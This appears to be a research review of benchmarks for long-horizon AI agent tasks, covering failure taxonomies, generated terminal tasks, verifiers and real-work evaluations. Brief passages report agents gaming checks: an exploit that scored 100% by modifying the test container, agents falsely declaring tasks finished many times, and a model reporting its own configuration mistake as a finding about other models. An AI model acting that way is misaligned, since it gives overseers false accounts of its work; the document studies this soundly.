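| Environment | A database renames its columns, and the agent keeps using the old names |
| Instruction | Told to change the permissions of all files except the user's own, the agent changes them all |
| False assumption | The agent enters an invented email address in a form |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer has finished |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores an early "new items only" rule that is still in its context |
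| History error accumulation | An early table lacks a filter, and every later analysis reuses it |
| Memory limitation | Earlier figures have dropped out of the agent's context |

An LLM judge labeled the 1,995 failed runs. Planning errors were the most common type in all four domains, at 95% for the robot, 79% for databases, 75% for websites and 37% for operating systems. On operating systems, misunderstood instructions accounted for another 26%. Memory limitations made up 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Claude Sonnet 4 more often misread the state of its environment.

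Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. Their charts don't establish this because they group failures by domain and model, not by length. History error accumulation, the failure type that most directly describes compounding mistakes, appeared only in operating-system tasks, in 0.1% of failures. Either early mistakes rarely ruin later steps, which would contradict much of the other evidence, or the judge usually assigns such runs to another type.

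One published example shows how hard it can be to tell the failure types apart. An agent counting the word "error" in seven log files noticed that its output had eight lines instead of seven and opened the file to find out why. It then counted the files in an unrelated folder. The paper calls this history error accumulation, but someone else could reasonably call it forgetting. On the pilot set of 40 failed runs, two human experts agreed at a kappa of only 0.61. The judge's higher figure of 0.84 comes from a comparison with one person, so it may partly reflect that person's interpretation of the types. Forty runs are also too few to test the judge on rare types.

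GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both date from 2025, so the task lengths at which they broke down are weak evidence about current agents. Agents can improve quickly on long software projects. In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), where agents build complete web products through a series of feature requests, the share of fully working products rose from 3% to 53% over three releases within one model family. HORIZON's method remains useful, but researchers would have to repeat the experiment with newer models to find the current limits.

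### The same subtask alone and inside a project

Lengthening a task always adds new content, which may be harder than the original. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, December 2026) avoids this problem by testing the same subtask under two conditions. Its 32 everyday projects, contributed by people from various backgrounds, take place in a simulated world with 70 web applications. A single project can take thousands of steps, and later stages depend on decisions, calculated values and files from earlier ones. Programs and rubrics check an average of 195 criteria per project.

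The best model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a more capable one. No configuration completed a whole project. Chua then gave agents some of the subtasks on their own, with identical scoring criteria, and they did substantially better than on the same subtasks inside a project.

Comparing a subtask alone with the same subtask inside a project gives the most direct evidence in realistic work that a long project makes its parts harder. The subtask and its grading are the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference in performance. But the comparison measures the combined effect of at least three things. If an agent chooses the wrong travel dates in an early subtask, it will fail a later hotel booking even if it makes no new mistakes. It may also have lost track of a requirement in a long record, or used most of its budget before reaching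 the later subtask.

There is a similar gap in programming, though the comparison is weaker. OpenHands, which develops a coding agent, reports that leading agents often score above 80% on isolated tasks. On EvoClaw, a benchmark in which agents keep developing the same software and must build on their earlier changes, the best system in the first release scored 38%. If the isolated scores come from other benchmarks, some of this gap is due to differences in the tasks rather than the length of the project.

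### Supplying the plan

An agent can fail a long task because it doesn't know what to do next or because it makes a mistake in doing it. Sinha and colleagues separate the two causes by giving the model the knowledge and the plan, so that it only has to execute. In their running-total task, the knowledge is a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. The plan is the words named in each turn, whose numbers the model adds to the total. If three successive turns name "river" (14), "stone" (−30) and "cloud" (52), the correct totals are 14, −16 and 36. The researchers also found with this task that earlier errors make later ones more likely.

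Task length depends on the number of turns and the number of words per turn, *K*. With *K* = 1 and no reasoning before the answer, all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns, even for Qwen3-32B, the best of them. The task didn't require planning or remembering facts from training, yet larger models still lasted considerably more turns than smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues infer that failing a longer version of a simple task doesn't prove that a model can't reason.

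Reasoning made a much larger difference. Another experiment presented all the words at once and measured the largest number of words for which the model got the total right at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could not handle more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. These numbers are from 2025, but the method works for any model because a program can generate new word lists of any length.

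Removing earlier turns from the context helped keep errors from causing more errors in non-reasoning models. Asking these models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Harness designers face a trade-off when removing turns, because those with old mistakes may also contain facts the agent still needs.

Any agent with a terminal could avoid the problem by adding the numbers with a short script. Sinha and colleagues respond that much reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a program, and that even calling the right tools in the right order takes reliable execution. They also concede that a model could in principle add up the words in one turn in parallel, so the 2,176 words do not require 2,176 dependent steps.

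Chen (2026), in *Take It From Here*, applies a similar idea to real programming. The agent takes over a project with a long history of requests and must work out which requirements still apply, then make the next requested change. Six combinations of model and harness each attempted 37 changes. With the full history, they fully delivered the change in 11 of 222 attempts (4.95%). When Chen gave them the correct list of requirements, this rose only to 18 of 222 (8.11%).

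When agents had the correct list of requirements, the software still built in 96% of cases and the tests of its existing functions passed in 91%, but the tests of the new change passed in only 9%. Although no configuration reconstructed the requirements completely correctly, implementing them was the larger obstacle. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, by contrast, an expert's plan more than tripled Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate in customer service. The main obstacle in a long task therefore depends on the kind of work, so results from a single puzzle don't generalize to all long tasks.

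### Longer records and hidden rules

AgentLongBench, from January 2026, varies the amount of text an agent has to keep track of, from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. It generates the text by simulating an agent that solves guessing puzzles, so the text is a record of questions, feedback and tool results instead of an ordinary document. Models were good at finding a single fact in these records but struggled to combine facts from different places. They had more trouble with a few very long tool results than with many short exchanges. This suggests that the amount of text a model must use to answer a question matters more than the number of turns.

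UltraHorizon (2025) tests exploration instead. Agents must discover hidden rules by experimenting in three artificial environments, including a simulated genetics laboratory. Runs average more than 200,000 tokens and 400 tool calls in the heaviest setting, compared with about 35,000 tokens and 60 calls in the standard setting. People scored higher than the agents, and allowing more steps did not close the gap. Agents need the result of one trial to choose a useful next one, so these tasks probably require more depth than the grid puzzles. However, the number of calls is still a realized horizon.

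### From puzzles to science and office work

Critics can object that performance on puzzles doesn't predict performance at work. A timetable puzzle has one right answer, complete rules and a handful of tools. Once an agent has the candidates' prices and credits, an ordinary program can check all 288 combinations instantly. Real work allows several good plans, and the agent's choice of plan affects which actions are available and how hard they are. Sinha and colleagues accept much of this, and consider progress on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Agents that can hand the arithmetic to a program may not need even that progress.

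The best evidence that findings from controlled experiments transfer to more realistic tasks is about how errors lead to further errors, not about overall scores. Sinha and colleagues report that this also happened on ALFWorld (household chores simulated in text), WebShop (simulated online shopping) and GAIA (questions that require research and tools). Lee's analysis of tool calls in Toolathlon supports the same conclusion, although it is observational. Because the effect appears in both a controlled puzzle and less artificial tasks, it is unlikely to be specific to the puzzle, but it may be specific to the models of 2025.

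Yang and colleagues offer weaker evidence. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model solved between 37 and 43 of the 54 puzzles of each kind, and they take this consistency as a sign that the subject makes little difference. But all six kinds share the same grid, tools and types of constraint, so the result mainly shows that changing the contents of the cells, such as from meals to computer parts, doesn't matter. Larger models in the same family also score higher, as they do on most tests. Yang and colleagues don't compare models that are equally good at short tasks but decline at different rates as puzzles get longer, which would be a stronger test. If the model that declines faster on puzzles also declines faster on real projects, the puzzle measures something specific about length.

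The closest controlled evidence for business comes from HORIZON's web tasks, some of which use the administration pages of an online shop, and from HandsOffBench, whose everyday projects involve many of the same applications as office work. Neither experiment includes a company's approvals, policies and shared records. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* shows that controlled experiments can use established business tasks, but it varies the size of the harness rather than the length of the task. It keeps 802 tasks from EnterpriseOps-Gym and Agents' Last Exam the same while gradually adding tools, written skills or specialist agents to the harness. In the worst case, performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7% when more specialist agents became available.

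There is even less evidence for scientific tasks. UltraHorizon's genetics laboratory is invented, and none of these experiments lengthens an analysis of real research data. BixBench3 compared files by how far they were from the raw data, but this didn't isolate length either.

BixBench3 could support a better experiment because it includes the published file for every graded stage. Researchers could give an agent the correct intermediate files from the worm study, ask only for the final gene lists, and compare its score with its score on the same lists in a full run. The grader and the final step would be identical, so any difference would come from the earlier analysis. EnterpriseOps-Gym would allow the same test for office work. Its experts recorded every step of their solutions, so an agent could take over a 12-step case after the eighth step, with all the records in the right state.

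## Generating long tasks inside real software

A puzzle generator like the one in AgentCE-Bench can set a task's length precisely, but agents only meet obstacles that its designers thought of. Real software adds unplanned ones, such as an unusual default setting or a file that still points to a folder's old location. Huang and colleagues try to combine control over length with these unplanned obstacles. In their method, the designers control how many stages a task has, and an AI agent builds the task inside working software, basing it on problems the agent runs into there.

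### Doing the work before writing the task

The method starts from existing software environments, mostly from TerminalWorld, the collection based on recorded terminal sessions. Huang and colleagues kept 136 environments, at most one for each kind of system. A language model judged whether each environment contained real software rather than stand-ins, whether several components worked together, and whether the software was uncommon.

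The generating agent explores an environment, chooses a goal that a user of the software might have, and divides it into three to six segments. It writes the instruction for the first segment and carries out the work. It then writes the reference solution and the checks, based on what the software did. The solution runs in a clean copy of the environment, which shows whether it relies on a change the agent made by hand and did not record. The next segment starts from the resulting state.

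Each segment has at least one key step, where the usual approach fails with or without an error message. The next segment must use something that exists only after the agent has dealt with this step. The instruction states the goal and names every file, port and account that the checks rely on, but doesn't mention the problem or its solution.

One task involves a plugin for VPN connections. In the third of six segments, the agent has to place the plugin in a staging folder so that pppd, the installed connection program, can load it from there. Copying the file into the right subfolder causes no error, but this doesn't show that the plugin works. To test the copy, the agent has to load it by its full path, because pppd searches its own system folder when given only the plugin's name. In the fourth segment, the agent has to create an archive of the staging folder that works elsewhere. An ordinary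 archive unpacks without errors, but its files still refer to the old location. The agent then turns the archive into an installable package and finally moves the whole installation to a new folder. The task has an estimated depth of 40 turns, although its reference solution is 162 lines long.

The checks inspect the running software's state instead of looking for particular commands. In the third segment, for example, a check starts pppd and looks for the message that the plugin has loaded. The last segment's checks also cover earlier results, so an agent that breaks something during the final move fails the task.

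### Replaying solutions with steps removed

To test whether the key steps matter, Huang and colleagues reran the reference solutions of all 105 finished tasks with parts removed. If a key step is essential, removing it should make the checks fail in both its own segment and the next.

| Part removed | Checks that should fail | How often they failed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole segment | Those of the same segment | 601 of 602 (99.8%) |
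| The key step | Those of the same segment | 598 of 604 (99.0%) |
| The key step | Those of the next segment | 421 of 500 (84.2%) |

In about one case in six, the next segment passed even though the key step was missing, so it didn't depend on that step as intended. The replays also follow only the reference solution. They show that this solution needs its earlier steps, but another agent might do the later work without them.

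Huang and colleagues ran two further tests to see where the depth comes from. They could compare 35 of their tasks with the original task from the same environment. An agent could do 26 of the original tasks in a single turn, while all 35 new ones had a depth of at least 20, so the software alone doesn't make a task deep. To check whether handing out segments one at a time had created the depth, they also merged the segments of each of 25 tasks into a single instruction. The estimate stayed the same for eight tasks and fell for eight, usually by one cap. The measuring model failed the other nine within the original number of turns. Huang and colleagues count these nine as no shallower than before, but the model may have failed them because it was unreliable.

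### Scores of six models

The 136 environments produced 105 accepted tasks. Generating them cost $113.66, or $1.08 per accepted task, excluding the cost of measuring depth and testing models.

| Model | Runs that passed | Average share of segments passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47% | 0.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40% | 0.64 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 30% | 0.50 |
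| GPT-6 Luna | 20% | 0.43 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 17% | 0.38 |

The top two scores cover fewer tasks than the others. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety systems refused some tasks as possible security risks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned empty responses on three more. This left 90 tasks for Sonnet and 98 for GPT-6.1 Sol. All six models have results for 90 tasks, and 29 of those were solved by none of them. The comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, so the strongest agents might do better.

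Errors compound over segments as they do over single steps. Let *r*₁ be the share of runs that pass the first segment, *r*₂ the share of the remaining runs that pass the second, and so on. The share that passes all six is the product of these rates, and their geometric mean *g* summarizes the reliability per segment:

*g* = (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*₆)^(1/6)

Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a *g* of 0.88 and passes all six segments in 47% of runs (0.88⁶ gives 0.46 because *g* is rounded). GLM-5.3-Flash has a *g* of 0.74 and passes all six in 16%. A difference of 14 percentage points per segment thus becomes a nearly threefold difference over the whole task. These figures don't show that errors are independent or equally common in every segment, because *g* is calculated from the share of runs that pass all six.

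Some failures had little to do with length. GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash submitted their work unchecked within three turns in about a fifth of their runs. In one case, GPT-6 Luna sent five commands at once. The first stopped to ask for confirmation and took the following commands as its input, and GPT-6 Luna ended the segment without reading the output. GLM-5.3-Flash broke its terminal session in 13% of runs, usually with a setting that closes the session as soon as any command fails. A more fault-tolerant harness could prevent these broken sessions.

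### Extending tasks round by round

*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead lengthens existing tasks, starting with 639 from TerminalWorld. In each round, DeepSeek-V4-Pro adds steps to a task's reference solution, then adapts the environment, checks and instruction to match. If the new solution passes the adapted checks in a fresh environment and the instruction covers what those checks test, the task can be lengthened again in the next round. In a three-round trial, 74% of candidates passed validation when the model wrote the solution first, compared with 55% when it wrote the instruction first.

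Fifteen rounds produced 37,484 tasks at about five cents each. One series began with the agent comparing two pairs of data files in three output formats, which took ten lines of commands. By round 15, the agent also had to repair the configuration and the data, regenerate every comparison, reconcile the expected and observed numbers of changes, and pass a test suite. That solution took 347 lines. Across all tasks, the median solution grew from 67 lines in the first round to 374 in the last, while the median instruction grew only from 85 to 122 words.

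DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of first-round tasks within four attempts, but only 2.5% of those from round 15. This decline is steeper than the tasks' added length would predict. The average scores of all attempts and of failed attempts imply that about 85% of single attempts passed in the first round and about 2% in the last. Over the same rounds, the median number of commands rose from 40 to 244. If every command carried the same risk of failure, the single-attempt success rate would have fallen only to a little under 40%. The added steps may be harder, or long tasks may make each step less reliable, as in Zhao's experiments. Some of the later tasks may also be faulty.

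Tasks that require more work aren't necessarily deeper, and Huang and colleagues found in their audit that most of the solved tasks from this collection were shallow. Segmented generation makes each segment depend on the one before, but it costs about twenty times as much per task and has produced far fewer tasks. Repeated rewriting also reduces variety. The typical overlap in wording and code between a task and the most similar task in the same round rose from 22% to 46%.

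### Rebuilding software from examples

The team behind recursive synthesis, most of whom work at Tencent, also built a benchmark of long terminal tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, introduced it in July with 46 tasks. Many of these give the agent a deliberately broken project, such as a program that should detect heatwaves and droughts in climate data, and ask for a repair. A task's score *R* is the weighted average of its subtask scores *r*ₖ, each between 0 and 1:

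*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

Hidden test cases, which rename fields, remove values or add noise, carry most of the weight in the score. For instance, if the visible checks had a weight of 1 and the hidden ones 4, an agent that passed all the visible checks and a quarter of the hidden ones would score (1 + 4 × 0.25) / 5, or 0.4.

Such projects take a long time to build by hand, so version 2.0 adds 30 tasks generated from working scientific and engineering programs. Li and colleagues run each program on nine scenarios with different inputs. The agent sees the inputs and outputs for six scenarios and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The grader tests the agent's program on the other three, so memorizing the six known outputs isn't enough.

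In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to 500 workflows and generated 3,000 tasks. In one, the agent sees an example of a box with a snap-on lid that is 16 millimeters high, and the hidden test requires a height of 21 millimeters. Of eight models, only GPT-5.6 Sol produced a correct box. The others produced valid 3D files, but of flat plates. Qwen3.8-Max solved 22.8% of all tasks on its first attempt. In 1,591 of the 2,781 cases examined, its program gave the same output for different hidden inputs, so the program hadn't captured how the output depends on the input.

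The researchers kept only tasks that an agent could not solve by copying the example outputs. Without this filter, copying solved 6.8% of the tasks. Even on the tasks they kept, copied outputs matched 34% to 44% of the individual values. A partial score of 0.4 on this kind of task could therefore come from copying alone, unless the grader checks for copying, as version 2.0 does.

### Checkpoints over three hours

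In version 2.0, the verifier scores the agent's work every 30 minutes for three hours. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 0.95, close to a full solution, on 37 of the 77 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 32 and Kimi K3 on 17. On the 30 reconstruction tasks, the average score across all 15 models is 0.65 with partial credit and 0.22 without it. Astra reached 0.95 on 24 of these tasks, so they may soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. Of the other 47 tasks, Astra reached 0.95 on 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 14.

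The checkpoints show that the time limit affects the ranking. About 42% of the solutions came after the first hour, and Tencent's slow hy4 model would have ranked ninth instead of fourth if the runs had ended then. Scores seldom fell during a run, but 65 runs ended clearly below an early checkpoint, mostly in games and puzzles, where a bad move can undo earlier progress.

The last hour of a run costs the most because the history is resent. Across all models, that hour accounted for 51% of the spending but only 21% of the solutions. At list prices, testing GPT-6 Astra cost about $397 per task, several hundred times what Huang and colleagues paid to generate a task.

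### Why the two versions don't compare

| | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 46 | 77 |
| Time limit | 90 minutes | 3 hours |
| If the agent wrongly declares the task finished | The run ends | The agent continues |
| Best model | Grok 4.5, 13 of 46 | GPT-6 Astra, 37 of 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 46 | 32 of 77 |

The best score rose from 28% to 48%, but this is weak evidence of progress between July and October. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both versions, and the share of tasks it solved also rose, from 15% to 42%. Many of the additional tasks it solved are new reconstruction tasks. On the remaining 47 tasks, 46 of which come from the first version, it solved 14, up from 7.

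The longer time limit explains little of this doubling. After one hour in version 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.53 on these tasks, while the best model in the first version, Grok 4.5, reached 0.51 in 90 minutes. Other changes probably matter more. The designers repaired faulty tasks and parts of the harness, and ran the models with a very high reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol used about eight times as many tokens per task as before.

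The harness in version 2.0 also checks an agent's claim that it has finished a task, and lets the agent continue if the claim is false. In the first version, 19% of unsuccessful runs ended because the agent stopped too early. Under version 2.0, GPT-6 Astra claimed to be finished an average of 24 times on each task it failed. The new version therefore hardly penalizes agents for failing to check their own work.

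### Checks written by models

Generated tasks need accurate verifiers, which language models cannot yet write reliably. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests verifiers that agents write from only the instruction and starting environment. Even the verifiers produced by the paper's own method accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. The benchmarks' official verifiers more often made the opposite mistake and accepted wrong answers. *Veritas* also describes an exploit that scored 100% on three programming and terminal benchmarks without solving any task, because the tests ran in a container that the agent could modify.

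*VerifierBench* (2026) also found that generated verifiers are often too strict. It tested 19 models on 222 tasks, and most of the wrongful rejections it analyzed came from verifiers that rejected every solution. Agents often missed these mistakes because they tested their verifiers with solutions based on the same wrong assumptions.

Segmented generation and recursive synthesis both require a task to accept its own reference solution, so every task has at least one solution that passes. But the same model typically writes the solution and the checks, so the checks may accept only one way of doing the task. The 29 tasks that no model passed could be very hard, or their checks could reject valid answers. To find out, people would have to solve some of these tasks independently in different ways.

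The recursively generated tasks can pass validation and still be flawed. Even in round 15, a typical task's checks covered only 57% of the requirements in its instruction. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a language model review 15,000 of these tasks for use in training. Before a round of repairs, it accepted 5,902, rejected 5,847 and called the rest borderline. The reasons for rejection included hidden requirements and weak verifiers.

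Reconstruction tasks are easier to check because the reference program supplies the correct outputs. In a blind review of 200 outputs from the 3,000-task collection, people agreed with the verifier on 98% of them. Most disagreements involved numbers close to the permitted tolerance or different ways of representing the same 3D surface.

### The generating model and the terminal

The model that generates a task also influences what the task tests. In segmented generation, the key steps are problems that one agent noticed and solved. A problem it can't solve can't appear in a task, because there would be no working reference solution. However, a task can still be too hard for the same model to solve as a test-taker. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the round-15 tasks and then failed nearly all of them, because the solver has to find faults that the writer planted and already knows about.

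Task selection can have a similar effect. For the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the designers repeatedly adjusted the tasks until they were challenging for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and kept 46 of 120 candidates. The results may therefore understate this model's performance relative to others.

Developers also train models on generated tasks. Yang and colleagues raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49% to 64% by training it on recursively generated tasks. If training tasks and benchmark tasks come from the same generator, a model can learn the generator's typical obstacles, and its score will then overstate its ability with other software, even if the benchmark tasks are new.

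Most of the generated tasks are about maintaining software. Scripting, software development, system administration, software setup and version control make up 68% of the 15,000 tasks that Yang and colleagues selected. Huang and colleagues' tasks are somewhat more varied, but 66 of the 105 come from four technical categories. Science and high-performance computing account for only 1.3% of the tasks in the last round of recursive synthesis.

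### Science and business tasks within reach

These methods can cover scientific work done with terminal programs. The reconstruction tasks in version 2.0 include aligning protein measurements from different runs, analyzing shifts in X-ray diffraction patterns, and converting climate data to a new grid without changing the totals. They test whether an agent can infer what a program does, which is narrower than reaching a scientific conclusion. It is also unknown how many turns the tasks require, and a capable agent might need few because all the examples are available from the start.

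Segmented generation could produce longer analyses. Suppose one file in a gene-activity study labels a chromosome "1" and another labels it "chr1". A counting program may then report zeros without raising an error. The agent would have to notice this and correct the names, because the next segment uses the counts to compare gene activity between samples. A generator working in real genetics software could run into such problems without anyone planning them, and the checks could recompute the counts from the data.

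Business tasks can be generated this way if a program can check the resulting change in the software. For example, an open-source accounting system running in a container could provide the tasks for a month-end close. The system might import a bank file without an error but swap the day and month in some dates. The agent would need to correct the dates for the next segment, matching payments to invoices, and a database query could check the ledger. Inventory, purchasing and customer-service systems would also work if they have a command line or another interface that an agent can use offline.

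Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench includes four hand-built, multi-stage professional tasks. In one, the agent analyzes a private-equity purchase of the gym chain Planet Fitness over 19 stages. In another, it answers legal questions over 70 stages, using about 600 documents. A generator could produce similar tasks when each stage has an exact answer, such as a purchase price or a contract deadline. It would have much more trouble with a negotiation or a manager's approval, because the software contains no person whose response the generating agent could record.

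## What the benchmarks leave out

Approvals and negotiations are hard to generate, and few benchmarks include them. The table compares 19 of the main benchmarks by what they test. It lists an ability only if the benchmark was designed to require it and the score reflects how well the agent handles it, so some entries are a matter of judgment.

| Benchmark | Task source | Setting | Length, in its own unit | Grader | Aspects tested |
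|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | Experts | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity | Seconds to over a day of human time | Program | Dependencies, recovery |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Experts | Terminal | Median depth of 1 turn | Program | Recovery |
| SWE-Marathon | Experts | Software products | 40 to 400 human hours | Tests and a model | State, checking |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Experts and a generator | Terminal | 3-hour limit | Program | Exploration, recovery |
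| Huang and colleagues' tasks | Generator | Terminal | Median depth of 40 turns | Program | Dependencies, exploration, recovery |
| scBench-Long | Published studies | Cell biology | 4 to 65 minutes per run | Program | Dependencies, judgment |
| BixBench3 | Published studies | Biological data | 695 turns per run | Program | State, dependencies |
| FrontierPhysics | Physicists' projects | Physics | 270 days of human research | Numerical checks and a model | Exploration, judgment |
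| *Into the Unknown* | Scientists' proposals | Computational science | 14 hours per run | Model | Checking, judgment |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Simulated company | Office and IT work | 9 expert steps | Database queries | Dependencies, exploration, rules |
| World of Workflows | Simulated company | IT records | 13 steps | Goal and rule checks | Exploration, rules, checking |
| LH-Bench | Designs and documents | Websites, courses | 70 to 98 tool calls (websites) | Models | Dependencies, recovery |
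| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' projects | 55 fields | Days or weeks of human work | Mostly programs | State, dependencies |
| CoworkerBench | Simulated offices | 60 occupations | One working day | Required and forbidden actions | Exploration, rules, waiting |
| E-Commerce Bench | Simulated market | Online stores | 365 simulated days | Final assets | State, judgment |
| SentinelBench | Scripted events | Websites | 10 minutes per run | Program | Waiting |
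| EdgeBench | Selected hard problems | Science, software, games and others | 12 hours per run | Hidden tests and criteria | State, recovery |
| AgentCE-Bench | Generator | Planning puzzles | 1 to 21 hidden slots | Program | Dependencies |
| HandsOffBench | People's everyday projects | 70 web applications | Up to thousands of steps | Programs and rubrics | State, dependencies |

Nine of the benchmarks test dependencies, but only three test standing rules. All three simulate offices, and two of them have short tasks, averaging 9 and 13 steps. BixBench3 has very long runs, but no company policy applies to them. So hardly any benchmark tests whether an agent still obeys an early rule hundreds of turns later, even though this is where compressing the context does harm. Scientists also work under standing rules, such as limits on who may see patient data, but none of the science benchmarks in the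 table tests such rules.

Benchmarks cover waiting even less. SentinelBench's longest waits last 40 minutes, and CoworkerBench compresses a working day into simulated time. Neither leaves an agent idle for a real week and then tests whether it remembers what it was waiting for. EdgeBench allowed the longest fixed run time, 72 hours on 18 tasks.

Four benchmarks test agents' judgment without quick feedback, but each has to grade that judgment by something measurable, such as an accepted answer, a model's score or a bank balance. Any colleagues or customers the agents deal with are programs or language models. No benchmark covers more than three of the eight aspects, so a high score on one is weak evidence of how well an agent handles several demands at once.

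### Gaps that surveys of the field report

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers and found throughout that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer. For example, the 0 successes in 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* don't show which agents did better or where they went wrong. Researchers respond by scoring individual steps when they evaluate and train agents.

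Chen and colleagues warn that using judges in both training and benchmarks can bias both in the same direction. Suppose a developer trains an agent with a judge that gives credit for keeping a progress file, and a benchmark's judge gives credit for the same thing. The agent's score will rise even if the agent finishes no more tasks. They also consider it unresolved how much of an agent's ability to do long tasks comes from the model rather than the harness.

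The survey's first search found 1,419 relevant papers, but only 10 were mainly about why long tasks fail, the limits of reliability or the oversight of long-running agents. The count is rough because one person classified the papers, mostly with keyword rules, and the search terms did not target oversight. A further search, mainly on this gap, added the remaining 128 papers. The survey also leaves out systems described only in blog posts and technical reports, where companies publish much of their evidence about real work.

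In 2025, Mohammadi and colleagues at the business software company SAP listed needs that companies have for agents and that researchers often overlook. Agents must respect each employee's access rights, perform reliably enough for audits, handle long and changing interactions, and comply with regulations. Newer benchmarks partly address these needs. CoworkerBench reports how often an agent succeeds in all three attempts at a task, and World of Workflows counts violated constraints. Access rights still get little attention. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, only 30 of 1,150 tasks are requests that the agent should refuse, and an employee's lack of permission is only one of the possible reasons for refusal.

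Mohammadi and colleagues also recommend testing whether an agent still succeeds after someone rewords the instruction, adds typos or includes misleading information. These tests are much more expensive for long tasks than for single questions. GPT-6 Astra cost $397 per task on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, so testing five wordings of each task would cost about $2,000 per task.

### Choosing which work to sample

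Designers of "real work" benchmarks have to decide which work to include. Some start from occupations, as in TheAgentCompany, GDPval and CoworkerBench. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue against choosing fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields, and think a benchmark for the best models should focus on those. Their GDPx has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and materials science, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

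A simple average of success rates across fields can differ from one weighted by jobs. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of tasks in a field with 2% of all jobs and at 10% of tasks in a field with 20% of jobs. The simple average is 35%, but the weighted average is about 15%. GDPx can show which model is most useful in its chosen fields, but not how much of the economy's work agents can do. It also averages only 19 tasks per field, so a 50% success rate in one field has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

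In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI sorted its own researchers' use of agents by type of work. It used Epoch AI's classification of AI research, which has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. OpenAI reported that agents' output grew in every category between January and August, but that high-level planning remained a minimal share. Output is a poor measure of importance, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence. Still, the result is consistent with the benchmarks, in which people nearly always choose the question.

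### Epoch AI's own tasks

In October, Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its employees' work, using 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The rubrics set the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, so a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to a model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision in every case.

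Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. It had failed to check its own work, and no error message would have revealed the mistake. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after receiving many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, while a human designer made a simple one.

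In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models, and again none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Benchmarks thus identified the two strongest models but did not show the large difference between them on this work.

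Both results come with reservations. If an agent could meet the standard on a share *q* of all such work, it would fail 11 independent tasks in a row with this probability:

(1 − *q*)¹¹

For *q* = 0.24, this is still 5%, so the October result doesn't rule out an agent that could do almost a quarter of this kind of work. Epoch AI also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If a test drops the tasks that models can do, its pass rate stays near zero however much the models improve. The employees also helped set the standard for judging whether an agent could replace them, and another organization might accept rougher work.

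The findings about judgment are less sensitive to these problems because they match other evidence. In METR's November tests, Kinniment and colleagues found that models struggled with tasks that no program can grade. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which could skew any benchmark that uses a model as a judge.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a larger sample of real work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index's 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. They include architecture, video, audio and data analysis. People compare the agent's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well.

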